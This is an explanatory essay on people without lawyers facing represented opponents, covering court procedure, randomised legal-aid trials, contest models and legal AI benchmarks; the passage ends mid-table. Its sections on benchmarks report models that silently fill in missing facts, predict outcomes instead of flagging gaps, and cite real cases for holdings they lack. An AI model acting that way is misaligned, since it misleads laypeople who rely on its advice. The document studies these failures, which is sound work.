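# AI assistance for people without lawyers whose opponents have lawyers and AI tools

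## How a civil case runs and what a lawyer changes

In a civil case, one person or organisation sues another, usually to get money, property or an order making the other side do or stop doing something. Examples include evictions, debt claims and suits against employers or insurers. In the United States, a criminal defendant who cannot afford a lawyer generally gets one at public expense, but the Supreme Court has declined to create a general right to a free lawyer in civil cases. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), it declined to require one even for a father who faced jail over unpaid child support. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer for a civil case can look for free legal aid, which is scarce, go to court without a lawyer, or do nothing. A person who conducts a case without a lawyer, unlike a represented party, is called a self-represented litigant, or a "pro se" litigant in American courts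 and a "litigant in person" in Britain.

Many self-represented litigants now ask AI chatbots for help, and opposing lawyers have AI tools too. Whether this narrows the gap between the two sides depends a good deal on what lawyers contributed before these tools existed, which is not as obvious as it seems.

### One case from start to finish

Suppose a warehouse worker believes her employer fired her because she was pregnant, and she wants to sue in a US federal court. Before she can sue, federal law requires her to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces discrimination law, within 180 days of the firing (300 in states with their own agency). She then has 90 days to sue after receiving the agency's notice that she may. People who sue without going to the agency first, or who let the 90 days pass, can lose a good claim before a judge considers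 its merits.

A case opens with the complaint, in which the plaintiff, the person suing, sets out what happened, which law the defendant broke and what they want. Laypeople tend to tell the story as they lived it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, in which chief judges and court clerks said that self-represented filings are often hard to read, omit material facts and bury important ones in a long chronological narrative. The paper also describes an experiment in which laypeople and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts on a mock court website. Retired judges, who did not know who had written each claim, rated the lay claims lower overall, with outliers in both directions. In our worker's case, her manager's remark that a pregnant packer was no use to him might appear on page nine,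 after eight pages about shift rotas. She must also deliver the complaint to the employer within 90 days in the manner the rules prescribe, and simply emailing it is usually not enough.

The employer then has 21 days to respond, for example by filing an answer, which admits or denies each allegation and raises any defences. This deadline matters most when the self-represented litigant is the defendant. A defendant who does not respond or appear risks a default judgment, in which the claimant wins without the court testing the claim. Many debt and eviction cases end that way. Defendants who do respond often send a letter explaining why they fell behind. The letter may concede the debt and not mention that it is too old to sue on, which would have been a complete defence. Under the federal rules, an allegation that the answer does not deny generally counts as admitted. Our worker could face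 the same risks if the employer files a counterclaim against her.

Instead of answering, the employer may file a motion to dismiss, which argues that the complaint would fail even if every fact in it were true. Since two Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009, a federal complaint has needed enough factual detail to make the claim plausible. The manager's remark and its date count toward this, but "They discriminated against me" does not because it is a conclusion. A typical lay response repeats how unfair the firing was when it should show which paragraph of the complaint supports which part of the legal test. Some people send no response, and some courts treat silence as agreement. If the motion succeeds, the court dismisses the case, which ends it without a judgment for the claimant.

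Courts are a little more lenient when they read documents from a person without a lawyer. In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), an Illinois prisoner had sued state officials over solitary confinement and injuries he said he suffered there. The lower courts dismissed the suit, but the Supreme Court revived it and held his complaint to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers". A judge who follows *Haines* looks for any claim that the facts could support, even if the litigant cited the wrong statute or none. But the judge cannot add facts that the litigant left out, and the leniency mostly doesn't extend beyond reading documents. In *McNeil v. United States* (1993), the Court refused to excuse a self-represented prisoner who had sued before finishing a required administrative step, and in *Pliler v. Ford* (2004) it held that trial judges have no duty to act as a litigant's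 counsel. The UK Supreme Court was similarly strict in *Barton v Wright Hassall* (2018). Mr Barton, who had no lawyer, had emailed his claim form to solicitors who had not agreed to accept it by email, and the court let his claim lapse by three votes to two.

If the worker's case survives, discovery begins, and each side demands documents, written answers and sworn interviews from the other. She needs the employer's emails and the records of who else lost a job that month, but nobody will send them unless she asks in the right form. She also has to answer the employer's requests. A request for admission lists statements for her to accept or deny, and if she does nothing for 30 days, the court treats them all as true. The employer can then seek summary judgment, a decision without a trial on the ground that the parties have no real dispute about the facts. To defeat it, she must point to sworn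 evidence, and an unsworn letter to the judge doesn't count.

Most cases that get this far settle. A person without a lawyer often doesn't know what the claim is worth, or what else she gives up by signing a settlement. If there is a hearing, she may bring a colleague's signed note instead of having the colleague testify, and the other side's lawyer will object to the note as hearsay. After judgment, the loser has 30 days to appeal in most federal civil cases, and a winner has to collect the money herself because the court does not do it.

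Most of these mistakes concern dates, forms and the choice of which facts to tell, and few come from misunderstanding the law itself. Lou and Shin reserve the word "lawyering" for turning a messy account into a usable legal claim. They distinguish it from legal reasoning, which starts once someone has framed the question clearly.

### How many people do this alone, and how they fare

According to Lou and Shin, at least one party has no lawyer in about three-quarters of the roughly twenty million civil cases in American state courts each year. Their figure goes back to a 2015 report by the National Center for State Courts. Tahk (2023) gives a range of 70% to 98% for some state courts.

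Self-representation is less common in federal courts. Tahk counts at least one self-represented party in 28% of federal district court civil cases from 1999 to 2018, more than 1.5 million cases. That includes suits by prisoners, who mostly file without lawyers. Excluding those suits, the long-run share is about 11%, but it has been rising. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, put it at 16.8% for the 2025 fiscal year.

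Self-represented plaintiffs in federal court lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to a commonly cited figure that ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* repeats. The figure leaves out the kinds of cases prisoners typically bring and counts only cases in which the court recorded a final judgment for one side or the other, which excludes most settlements. Among the cases counted, plaintiffs won 51% of judgments when both sides had lawyers, 4% when only the plaintiff lacked one, and 86% when only the defendant did. In employment discrimination cases like our worker's, plaintiffs without lawyers won 2% of judgments, against 13% where both sides had lawyers, so her odds would have been poor even with a lawyer.

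Nobody can tell how much of the gap between 4% and 51% comes from having a lawyer. Many plaintiffs' lawyers take a share of the winnings instead of a fee, so they accept strong cases and refuse weak ones, and the weak ones go ahead without them.

### The entry gap and the outcome gap

The win rates also leave out everyone who never got as far as a judgment. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, notes that scholars of access to justice have long separated formal entry into the legal system from actually obtaining a remedy there. The same distinction applies to the gap between the two sides. The entry gap is the difference in whether they can bring or answer a case at all, and the outcome gap is the difference in the results they get once a case is under way. The entry gap affects a tenant who never answers an eviction complaint, while the outcome gap affects our worker, who filed on time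 but lost on a motion to dismiss. A tool can narrow one gap without narrowing the other. For example, if far more people file complaints but nearly all of them lose, only the entry gap has narrowed.

Lawyers account for only part of the gap in outcomes. "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" (1974), by the American legal scholar Marc Galanter, divides litigants into "one-shotters", who go to court occasionally, such as a worker suing over a firing, and "repeat players", who go often over similar disputes, such as a large landlord, lender or insurer. The repeat player wrote the lease or loan agreement with a future lawsuit in mind. It spreads the cost of expertise and standard forms over hundreds of cases, it knows the clerks, and its threats are credible because it will be back in court soon.

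Galanter argued that a repeat player can risk losing any single case, so it can settle the disputes that might produce an unfavourable precedent and fight the ones that might produce a good one. Over the years, this shifts the rules in its favour. A one-shotter has only one case and no reason to accept less money today for a better rule later. Galanter thought that more and better lawyers would help one-shotters but leave much of this advantage in place, and he saw more promise in organising one-shotters into groups that could act like repeat players. The essay is speculative, as he said, but the mechanism is hard to dismiss. An AI tool that drafts a good answer for a tenant does not change the terms of the lease.

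### What happened when researchers assigned lawyers by lot

Separating a lawyer's contribution from the strength of the case requires assigning lawyers at random. Legal aid offices can do this fairly because they already turn people away. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, reviewed dozens of earlier comparisons of people with and without lawyers and found only two American studies credible, both of them randomised. The other comparisons could not rule out that people with stronger cases were more likely to get lawyers. D. James Greiner, a Harvard law professor, and his colleagues then ran their own trials in Massachusetts.

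*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports a randomised trial of 129 tenants facing eviction. Somewhat more than half were offered full representation by a legal aid lawyer. The others could still get "unbundled" help, meaning piecemeal assistance, for instance with the forms for an answer and for discovery. About two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes at the end of the case, against about one-third of the others. They also received payments or waived rent worth an average of 9.4 months' rent per case, against 1.9 for the others. Because both groups could get help with paperwork, the difference measures what a lawyer adds beyond it, which makes this trial especially useful for thinking about a chatbot that fills in forms.

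In the unemployment-benefit trial, an offer of representation had no clear effect on whether claimants won, but it delayed decisions. A Massachusetts worker whom the state has refused benefits, or whose former employer contests an award, gets a fresh hearing before an official called a review examiner. Greiner and Pattanayak worked with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run office that represents such claimants. Between 2008 and 2010 they randomised 207 people who had telephoned for help, of whom 78 received an offer of representation and 129 did not. Of those with the offer, 76% won, against 72% of those without. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51), and the paper's preferred estimate of the effect ranges from six percentage points worse to nine better. The average wait for a decision was 53 days with the offer and 37 without, because representatives need time to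 prepare, so claimants whom the state had wrongly refused went longer without income.

Greiner and Pattanayak doubted that the comparison was too weak to reveal a large gain in wins. About 39% of the people without an offer found a representative elsewhere, but more than 90% of the offered group had representation. That difference was big enough to reveal the delay, so it would probably have revealed a large gain in wins too. They thought three other explanations were more plausible.

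- People who telephone a legal aid office may be the ones who need it least. Among claimants appealing a refusal, those without an offer won 65% of the time, against 47% across the state.
- The examiner does much of a lawyer's job. A state official collects the documents beforehand, the examiner questions every witness first, and hearsay rules do not apply.
- The issues are fairly simple, and a claimant can usually prepare within a few weeks.

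They suspected that the first of these mattered a good deal, but said that they could not know without further trials.

The second explanation does the most to reconcile the two results. Eviction court is adversarial, and the judge largely leaves the parties to raise and prove their own defences, so a tenant who has the right form but cannot argue from it is still in trouble. In the unemployment hearing, the official asks the questions that an unaided claimant would not think to ask. A lawyer adds little there because the tribunal already does most of what a lawyer would do. If this explanation is right, the gap in outcomes depends as much on the forum as on the litigant, and the value of AI help should also vary from one forum to another.

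Another trial complicates that account, because it took place in an eviction court and still found no gain. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy randomised tenants in a Massachusetts Housing Court, where 85 received an offer of full representation and 99 got a referral to a "lawyer for the day", who helps people in the courthouse on the date of their hearing. The two groups were equally likely to keep their homes. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, lists several possible reasons. The lawyer-for-the-day programme may have been very good. A housing specialist also ran forceful mediation sessions and the judge pressed people to settle, which may have left full representation less room to change the result. The researchers also wondered whether the lawyers' style mattered, since those in this trial preferred brokering deals. Both eviction trials were too small to detect anything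 but a large effect, so a modest benefit in the Housing Court remains possible. All three trials included only people whom a legal aid office had already reached, which left out tenants who never opened their court papers.

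## When AI for both sides narrows the gap and when it widens it

Suppose a chatbot makes a tenant twice as good at arguing her case, and another AI tool makes her landlord's lawyer twice as good too. Whether she gains anything depends on how courts turn the two sides' efforts into a result. Economists often model this with a formula that Gordon Tullock, an American economist, published in 1980 to describe lobbying, in which rivals spend money on a prize that only one of them can win. Write *x* for one party's effective effort and *y* for the opponent's. The first party's chance of winning is then

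*p* = *x* / (*x* + *y*)

Effective effort means work that counts with the court, so a lawyer usually does more of it in an hour than a layperson does. Economists have used formulas called contest functions to study advertising, sport, war and lawsuits, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in their survey *Contest Functions*.

In this example, the layperson's effort is 1 and the lawyer's is 9. These numbers illustrate the formula and do not estimate the odds in any real court.

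| What AI does | Layperson's effort | Lawyer's effort | Layperson's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Triples both | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| Adds 3 to each | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| Multiplies the layperson's by 1.5 and the lawyer's by 3 | 1.5 | 27 | about 5% |
| Leads a layperson to respond who otherwise would not have | 1, up from 0 | 9 | 10%, up from 0% |

Only the ratio of the two efforts matters, so AI helps the layperson if it multiplies her effort by more than it multiplies the lawyer's. If her effort is 1 and the lawyer's is 9, adding 3 to each helps her because it quadruples her effort and raises the lawyer's by only a third.

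AI probably narrows the gap when it supplies basic knowledge that the lawyer already has, such as the deadline for an answer or the fact that a debt can be too old to sue on. It probably widens the gap when it speeds up work that the user already knows how to do, like searching 4,000 emails for the one that contradicts a witness, because a lawyer knows how to do more of that work. The size of the speedup may well differ too, since lawyers can buy professional legal tools that search a maintained database of law, while most laypeople use consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT.

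The table's last row concerns the entry gap. *Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game* (Farmer and Pecorino, 1999) treats the plaintiff's decision to sue and the defendant's decision to defend as decisions to enter the contest. In a hypothetical group of 100 tenants facing eviction, 40 respond and 4 win. If AI leads all 100 to respond and also triples everyone's effort, 10 win. A researcher who compared win rates only among tenants who responded would see 10% both before and after, and might conclude that AI had no effect.

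### Merits, forums and weak arguments

Tullock's basic formula doesn't account for who is right. A common fix weights each side's effort by the strength of its case. If the facts favour the layperson three to one, her chance rises from 10% to 25% (a weighted effort of 3 against 9), and tripling both sides' efforts leaves it at 25%. In Hirshleifer and Osborne's *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (2001), the result depends on the defendant's true fault and both sides' efforts, and how just it is depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault.

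Forums differ in how decisive effort is. To allow for this, economists raise each effort to a power, *r*:

*p* = *x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ)

A layperson who puts in 1 unit against her opponent's 9 wins 25% of the time when *r* is 0.5 and about 1% of the time when *r* is 2. The Massachusetts unemployment hearings probably have a low *r*, which would fit the trial's result. If so, a better tool on either side should matter less there than in a more adversarial court.

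Some of the table's lessons reverse under formulas in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. If such a formula still gives the layperson a 10% chance when her effort is 1 and her opponent's is 9, adding 3 to each side changes nothing. Tripling both cuts her chance to about 0.1%, because the difference grows from 8 to 24. This version fits default judgments badly, since a defendant who does nothing would still win about 8% of the time, but it might fit a contested trial better. Jia and colleagues point out that the two families of formulas are the same up to a logarithm, so choosing between them means making a claim about the scale on which effort persuades a judge, which is hard to observe.

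Both families also allow a party to win almost any case by spending enough. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, find this unrealistic and propose a formula in which only part of each side's argument is sound and the opponent can use the rest. If 60% of the plaintiff's argument is sound and 90% of the defendant's is, the plaintiff's chance of winning stays between 10% and 60%, however much either side writes. When the plaintiff's effort is 1 and the defendant's is 9, that chance is 15%.

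They require the sound share to exceed one half, because below that point each extra argument would help the opponent more than the person making it. This seems the most useful part of their model for thinking about chatbots. If a chatbot pads a decent complaint with weak claims, the sound share of the added claims can fall below one half even though the original complaint's did not, and the employer's lawyer will answer the weakest claim first. This is one possible explanation for why Cohen-Sasson found more citations but no better results in complaints that a detector marked as probably AI-written.

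### Hiring a lawyer, filing alone or not filing

Shah and Levy model the earlier decision, when someone with a possible claim can hire a lawyer, file alone or not file. Hiring a lawyer is worth the expected award minus the fee. Filing alone is worth the award the person expects without a lawyer, minus the value of the time and trouble it takes. Not filing is worth zero, and people in the model choose the option worth the most to them.

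In an example with invented figures, a worker's claim would bring in $12,000 on average with a lawyer who charges $10,000, leaving her $2,000. Alone, she would expect an award of $3,000 and go to trouble she values at $4,000, so she hires the lawyer. AI then cuts the trouble to $1,500 and raises her expected award without a lawyer to $4,000. Filing alone is now worth $2,500 to her, so she drops the lawyer. A colleague with the same claim, whose lawyer would charge $13,000, would not have filed before but now files alone.

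The colleague's entry narrows the entry gap. The worker has chosen sensibly because she is $500 better off, but her expected award has fallen by two-thirds, so the outcome gap has widened in her case. This assumes she knows her odds. If the chatbot has led her to expect $4,000 when the true figure is $1,000, she loses $500 and gives up the $2,000 that the lawyer would have left her. Shah and Levy include the effect of better or worse information in the expected award and leave the details to later work.

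Shah and Levy's model predicts that self-representation will grow most in cases where many people already doubted that a lawyer was worth the price. They expect these to be cases where drafting documents is the main cost, such as civil rights and consumer credit suits. A chatbot can help less with patent and securities fraud suits, which need long discovery and expert witnesses. Nobody can observe how close people were to going without a lawyer, so Shah and Levy use the share who did so before AI, which was 51% in one civil rights category and 3% in patent cases. Self-representation has since risen sharply in the categories where that share was high and has barely moved in the others.

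Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers economic hardship as a rival explanation. People behind on their debts get sued, lose homes and cannot afford lawyers, while patent holders and investors mostly can. Hardship would therefore also raise self-representation in the "simple" categories. This is a good reason not to treat the pattern as proof of AI's role, but it does not refute the reasoning about costs.

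The model has two gaps that matter more for the contest between the sides. It leaves out the opponent, so the award a person without a lawyer can expect does not fall when the other side's lawyer gets AI too. It also describes plaintiffs better than defendants, because a defendant who does nothing usually faces a default judgment for the full claim, while a plaintiff who does nothing gets zero. A tool that only helps someone file a basic answer could therefore be worth more to a defendant than to a plaintiff, if the defendant opens the court papers and asks for help.

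### The arms race

The table takes each side's effort as given, but litigants choose how much to do, and they do more when the work is cheaper. Suppose both sides stand to win or lose $50,000, and a unit of effective effort costs the layperson nine times what it costs the lawyer's client. If each side chooses the effort that leaves it best off given what the other does, each spends $4,500 in money or time under Tullock's formula, and the layperson wins 10% of the time. If AI cuts the cost of a unit of effort by two-thirds for both, each side does three times as much work but still spends $4,500, and the layperson still wins 10% of the time.

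Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, distinguish the outputs of American litigation, such as motions and briefs, from its outcomes, such as a settled dispute. They argue that AI makes outputs cheaper, but that both sides may need more of them to reach the same outcome because a case often depends on whose work is better, and that lawyers who bill by the hour have little reason to stop producing more.

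Curl and colleagues' main precedent is discovery. Searchable digital files could have made exchanging documents cheaper, but there were also far more of them to demand and search. A party can request too much to burden the opponent, or hand over too much to bury a damaging page. Parties obstructed each other before digitisation too, and one printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average litigation costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence on discovery is thin, and these figures don't separate the effect of digitisation from other changes in those years. They also come from big corporate cases, in which both sides have lawyers and many documents, whereas evictions usually involve few documents and a lawyer on at most one side.

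One reply is that doing more legal work improves its quality, which helps courts reach the right answer. Curl and colleagues respond that litigants also win by making a case expensive for the other side, and that the extra quality may not be worth the extra burden on judges. They accept that arms races have limits, since courts cap the length of filings and some legal questions are only so complicated. These limits favour the weaker side. If a page limit holds the lawyer's effort to 12 while AI triples the layperson's to 3, her chance of winning doubles to 20%.

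How much the weaker side gains also depends on how the stronger side reacts. In the model in Katz's *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, the judge weighs both sides' arguments, the merits and some chance, and an extra argument matters most when the case is close. If the underdog does more, the case gets closer and the favourite has reason to do more too. Extra effort by the favourite makes the case less close, so the underdog tends to give up. In the $50,000 example, if AI cuts costs by two-thirds for the layperson only, the lawyer's side roughly doubles its effort in response, but the layperson's chance of winning still rises from 10% to 25%. Katz shows that in his model this response can shrink the gain but cannot cancel it.

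Katz finds that when costs fall for both sides, both do more work, and the side whose returns diminish more slowly gains. Tullock's formula is the special case in which both sides' returns diminish at the same rate. In a debt claim on a standard loan agreement, the collector's lawyer has little to add after the agreement and the account statement, so cheaper legal work probably helps the defendant more. In an employment suit, the employer's lawyer can keep requesting documents and filing motions, so cheaper legal work probably helps the employer more. In Shah and Levy's data, both sides file more documents per case, which is consistent with an arms race but doesn't show who benefits.

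The gap also depends on what each side has at stake. In Katz's model, tripling what a party stands to gain has the same effect on its effort as cutting its costs by two-thirds, and he says this supports Galanter's view that repeat players have a lasting advantage. A lender that wants to protect a contract term it uses in thousands of loans has more at stake than a borrower who challenges it. But a tenant may value her home more than the landlord values getting it back a month sooner. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) reviews work showing that unequal stakes can keep the party with less to gain out of the contest.

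Sometimes the stronger side cannot keep up. Shah and Levy worry about federal agencies, which face more suits from people with AI but cannot easily add staff or cut the cost of responding. The gap narrows for those plaintiffs, at least until the agency adopts similar tools.

Most cases settle, so AI use by both sides also affects what people will accept. Thompson (2024) argues in *AI and the law* that cheaper litigation gives both sides less reason to settle. Suppose a worker and her employer agree that she has a 25% chance of winning $40,000, so the claim is worth $10,000, and a trial would cost each side $5,000. She would accept anything above $5,000, and the employer would pay up to $15,000. If AI cuts each side's cost to $1,000, the settlement range shrinks to between $9,000 and $11,000, and a fairly small disagreement about the odds is enough to send them to trial. But the least she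 will accept rises by $4,000, which is good for her. If AI cuts only the employer's costs to $1,000, the least she will accept stays at $5,000, while the most the employer will pay falls to $11,000.

### When the judge's time is fixed

All of this assumes that someone reads what the parties write. Suppose a judge has 100 hours for 100 cases with 60 pages of filings each, or one minute a page. If the number of cases doubles and each has 30% more pages, the judge has about 23 seconds a page. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. They expect judges either to take longer or to delegate more to assistants. Delay hurts the party who needs the money sooner, usually the one without a lawyer.

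A hurried judge's mistakes are unlikely to be random, so less attention to each page may not help the weaker side, even though more randomness in decisions usually raises the underdog's chances in Katz's model, as a low *r* does in Tullock's formula. According to Curl and colleagues, when debt collectors began to file suits cheaply and in bulk, some state courts handed cases to assistants or ran "judgeless courtrooms" with lax rules of evidence. If nobody checks whether the collector owns the debt, the mistakes mostly favour the collector. A judge with 23 seconds a page will also find it hard to give the generous reading that *Haines* requires, which takes longer than reading a lawyer's motion.

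## How the AI tools of laypeople and lawyers differ

How much AI helps each side depends on the tool and the person using it. Lawyers can buy products that few laypeople see, and in 2024 those products were clearly more reliable than a free chatbot. That lead has since nearly disappeared on the questions testers usually ask. What users tell the tool and what they do with its answers probably matter more now than which tool they have.

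### One question, two tools

Suppose a tenant in Massachusetts moves out and her landlord keeps her $1,800 deposit. He sent her a list of the damage on time, but the state's deposit law also required him to swear to it, and he did not. She asks a consumer chatbot on a free plan whether he can keep the money.

The chatbot can answer from what it learned in training or search the web first. If it searches, it reads a few pages, perhaps a state consumer guide, a legal aid site and a law firm's blog, and links to them in its answer. She will probably learn that the landlord should have sworn to the list and that a landlord who breaks the deposit law can owe three times the deposit. The chatbot may then offer to draft a letter demanding $5,400, which nobody will check unless she does.

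The landlord's lawyer asks a professional legal tool the narrower question of what a Massachusetts landlord owes if the list was on time but unsworn. The tool searches its vendor's database of statutes, court decisions and commentary, and passes the best matches to a language model, which writes a short memo. Each citation links to the full text. The two biggest services, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw and LexisNexis, also have citators, which index how later courts have treated each decision and flag decisions that are no longer good law.

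The memo should include *Phillips v. Equity Residential Management* (2017), in which the state's highest court held that a landlord who provides a defective list loses the right to keep the money but does not owe triple the amount for that reason alone. Because courts punish lawyers who cite cases wrongly, the lawyer reads the decision, then offers the tenant $1,800.

The chatbot could also have found *Phillips*, because the decision is free online. The tenant pays nothing for her answer, while the lawyer's firm pays for a subscription, often at a privately negotiated price.

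### Accuracy on questions that lawyers wrote

Early general models answered legal questions poorly. Lou and Shin cite a 2024 study in which 58% of GPT-4's answers about federal court cases contained made-up information, as did 88% of answers from Meta's Llama 2. Commercial legal tools from 2024 were better but still unreliable. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues (2025), which found that these tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

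Searching a maintained database gets rid of most invented cases, but a tool can still cite a real case for something the court did not decide. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) calls this misgrounding. For example, a tool might cite *Phillips* as authority for triple damages. This kind of error is harder to spot than an invented case because the link works and *Phillips* is about deposits.

By 2025 a general chatbot had caught up with legal AI products on accuracy. For *VLAIR* (2025), Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, collected 200 questions on American law from law firms. It put them to ChatGPT, three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the average for the legal products, but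 the legal products scored six points higher on the quality of their sources. When Vals AI combined accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products scored between 74% and 78% and the lawyers 69%.

The lawyers lost some points because their shorter answers left out elements on the marking sheet. They did better than the AI products on four of the ten question types, especially where context mattered. One question concerned a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised that it was about selling securities and got full marks, but the AI products took it for a real estate question or missed the right part of the California code. In Vals AI's first report, from February 2025, lawyers also beat the AI tools at marking up contracts and at research in company filings, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*.

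The biggest vendors are missing from the October 2025 comparison, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Vendors with good scores have little reason to withdraw, so the three products that stayed may be better than average, which would make ChatGPT's tie with them more impressive. But Westlaw and LexisNexis might still beat all four.

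Drozdov and colleagues at Vals AI set a harder test in 2026. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote 413 research questions and listed everything a correct answer had to contain, about nine items per question. An answer counted only if it included every item and its citations checked out. The researchers tested thirteen general models with access to web search and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% of the questions fully right. It earned 85% of the available points, so its failed answers were typically mostly right but lacked something essential.

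Without any search tools, the same model fell to 8.7%. So to compete with a legal product, a general model mostly needs something to search, and a free database is enough. Models got 20% of questions fully right when they had to reconcile several authorities, such as a statute and a decision that narrows it, compared with 30% of other questions.

Scores have kept rising. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a running leaderboard for the same test, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 5 November, with 55.8%. The leaderboard lists models but not Westlaw, LexisNexis or human lawyers. Thomson Reuters has published its own results. Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, report that the company's new legal model performs competitively with Claude Opus 4.8, which by November trailed the leaders on Vals AI's test by twelve points. The company has also had attorneys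 review its CoCounsel product on 50 complex tasks from its own benchmark. Writing about that review in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) argues that the choice of tasks determines what a good score means. That is right, and it is a reason to have someone other than the vendor choose the tasks.

General chatbots with search now do legal research as well as the legal products that Vals AI compared with ChatGPT, though they are slightly weaker on sources. It is still unclear how they would compare with the market leaders' research products.

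### Free and paid models

Vals AI's leaderboard also shows how much the choice of general model matters. These are some of its results from 5 November 2026.

| Model | Fully correct answers | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.8% | $8.74 | 52 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.3% | $23.06 | 57 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 55.3% | $0.59 | 5 minutes |
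| Claude Fable 5 | 49.5% | $9.79 | 22 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43.8% | $1.65 | 83 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.6% | $0.27 | 4 minutes |

According to *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), people who used Anthropic's Claude for free in July 2026 got Haiku 4.5 by default, while the top model for paying users was Fable 5. Haiku 4.5 scored 11% and Fable 5 scored 50%, a much larger gap than any between ChatGPT and the legal products. The gap may not last, because the newer small model, Haiku 5.5, is only six points behind Fable 5. A model that costs 59 cents a question also ties with one that costs $23, so good research no longer requires an expensive model.

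The table probably still overstates how well free chatbots perform. A chatbot usually replies within seconds or a few minutes, whereas these models had up to three hours and a case-law database. On the other hand, the questions were hard enough to occupy a junior lawyer, and most were harder than whether a landlord may keep a deposit. Scores also varied by subject, averaging 49% in health law and 16% in family law across all the models on the leaderboard. Many people with family law cases have no lawyer, but the family law average is based on only 22 questions.

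### Messy questions

Everyone who wrote a question for these tests knew which facts mattered. Lou and Shin argue that the scores therefore measure an upper bound, the performance a lawyer can get. Access to justice depends on a lower bound, the performance of the same model when a tenant without a lawyer describes her problem. A better model helps most when someone gives it a clear question, so benchmark scores could rise while the gap between lawyers and laypeople widens.

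When a question lacked information, models in one study filled in the missing details without saying so and carried on 41% of the time. In another study of such questions, training a model to reason better made it 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. If that pattern holds, the training that raises scores on legal exams also makes a model more likely to guess when a layperson forgets to mention something.

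Lou and Shin tested models on three altered versions of 100 English multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams. One version had a typo every two, three or four words. Another had ten or thirty sentences describing beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it. The third had descriptions of scenery between the sentences of the question. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed.

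The result is weak evidence about today's chatbots, and Lou and Shin present it as a starting point for discussion. All three models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano) were small and at least a year old. With only 100 questions, a change of a few points or a change in the ranking could be chance. The test put a typo in every other word, which is more than most people make. Lou and Shin chose descriptions of scenery because they are easy to ignore, and they expect irrelevant details of the dispute to harm the answers more.

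A bigger limitation is that every question still contained all the facts needed to answer it and listed the right answer among the options. The experiment tests messy wording, but not missing facts or a user's misunderstanding of the law, which Lou and Shin consider more serious problems.

### Missing facts

The tenant in Massachusetts never told the chatbot where her landlord kept the deposit, because it did not occur to her that this mattered. A tenant's lawyer would ask right away, because state law requires landlords to keep deposits in a separate, interest-bearing bank account, and a landlord who does not can owe three times the deposit. So her demand for $5,400 might be justified after all, for a reason that neither she nor the chatbot raised.

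*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much laypeople leave out. Sixteen undergraduates, eight of them law students, looked at the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each. Then, writing from memory as the plaintiff, they asked a legal assistant whether they would win. The law students included 87% of the facts that experts had marked as key to the dispute, and the others included 68% in messages of about the same length. The study is very small, and it's hard to say which way its artificial set-up biases the result, because people know their own disputes better than a stranger's but also have more irrelevant history to tell.

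The researchers then gave three advanced models messages that lacked essential facts. The models told the user what was missing only 4% to 7% of the time, and in 34% to 41% of cases they predicted the verdict anyway.

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues turned each of 432 Chinese judgments into two conversations, one complete and one missing facts that the court's decision depended on. Ten models predicted whether the court had granted each claim. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the court, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

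| Model | Facts missing | Facts missing, but the model may ask questions | All facts given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

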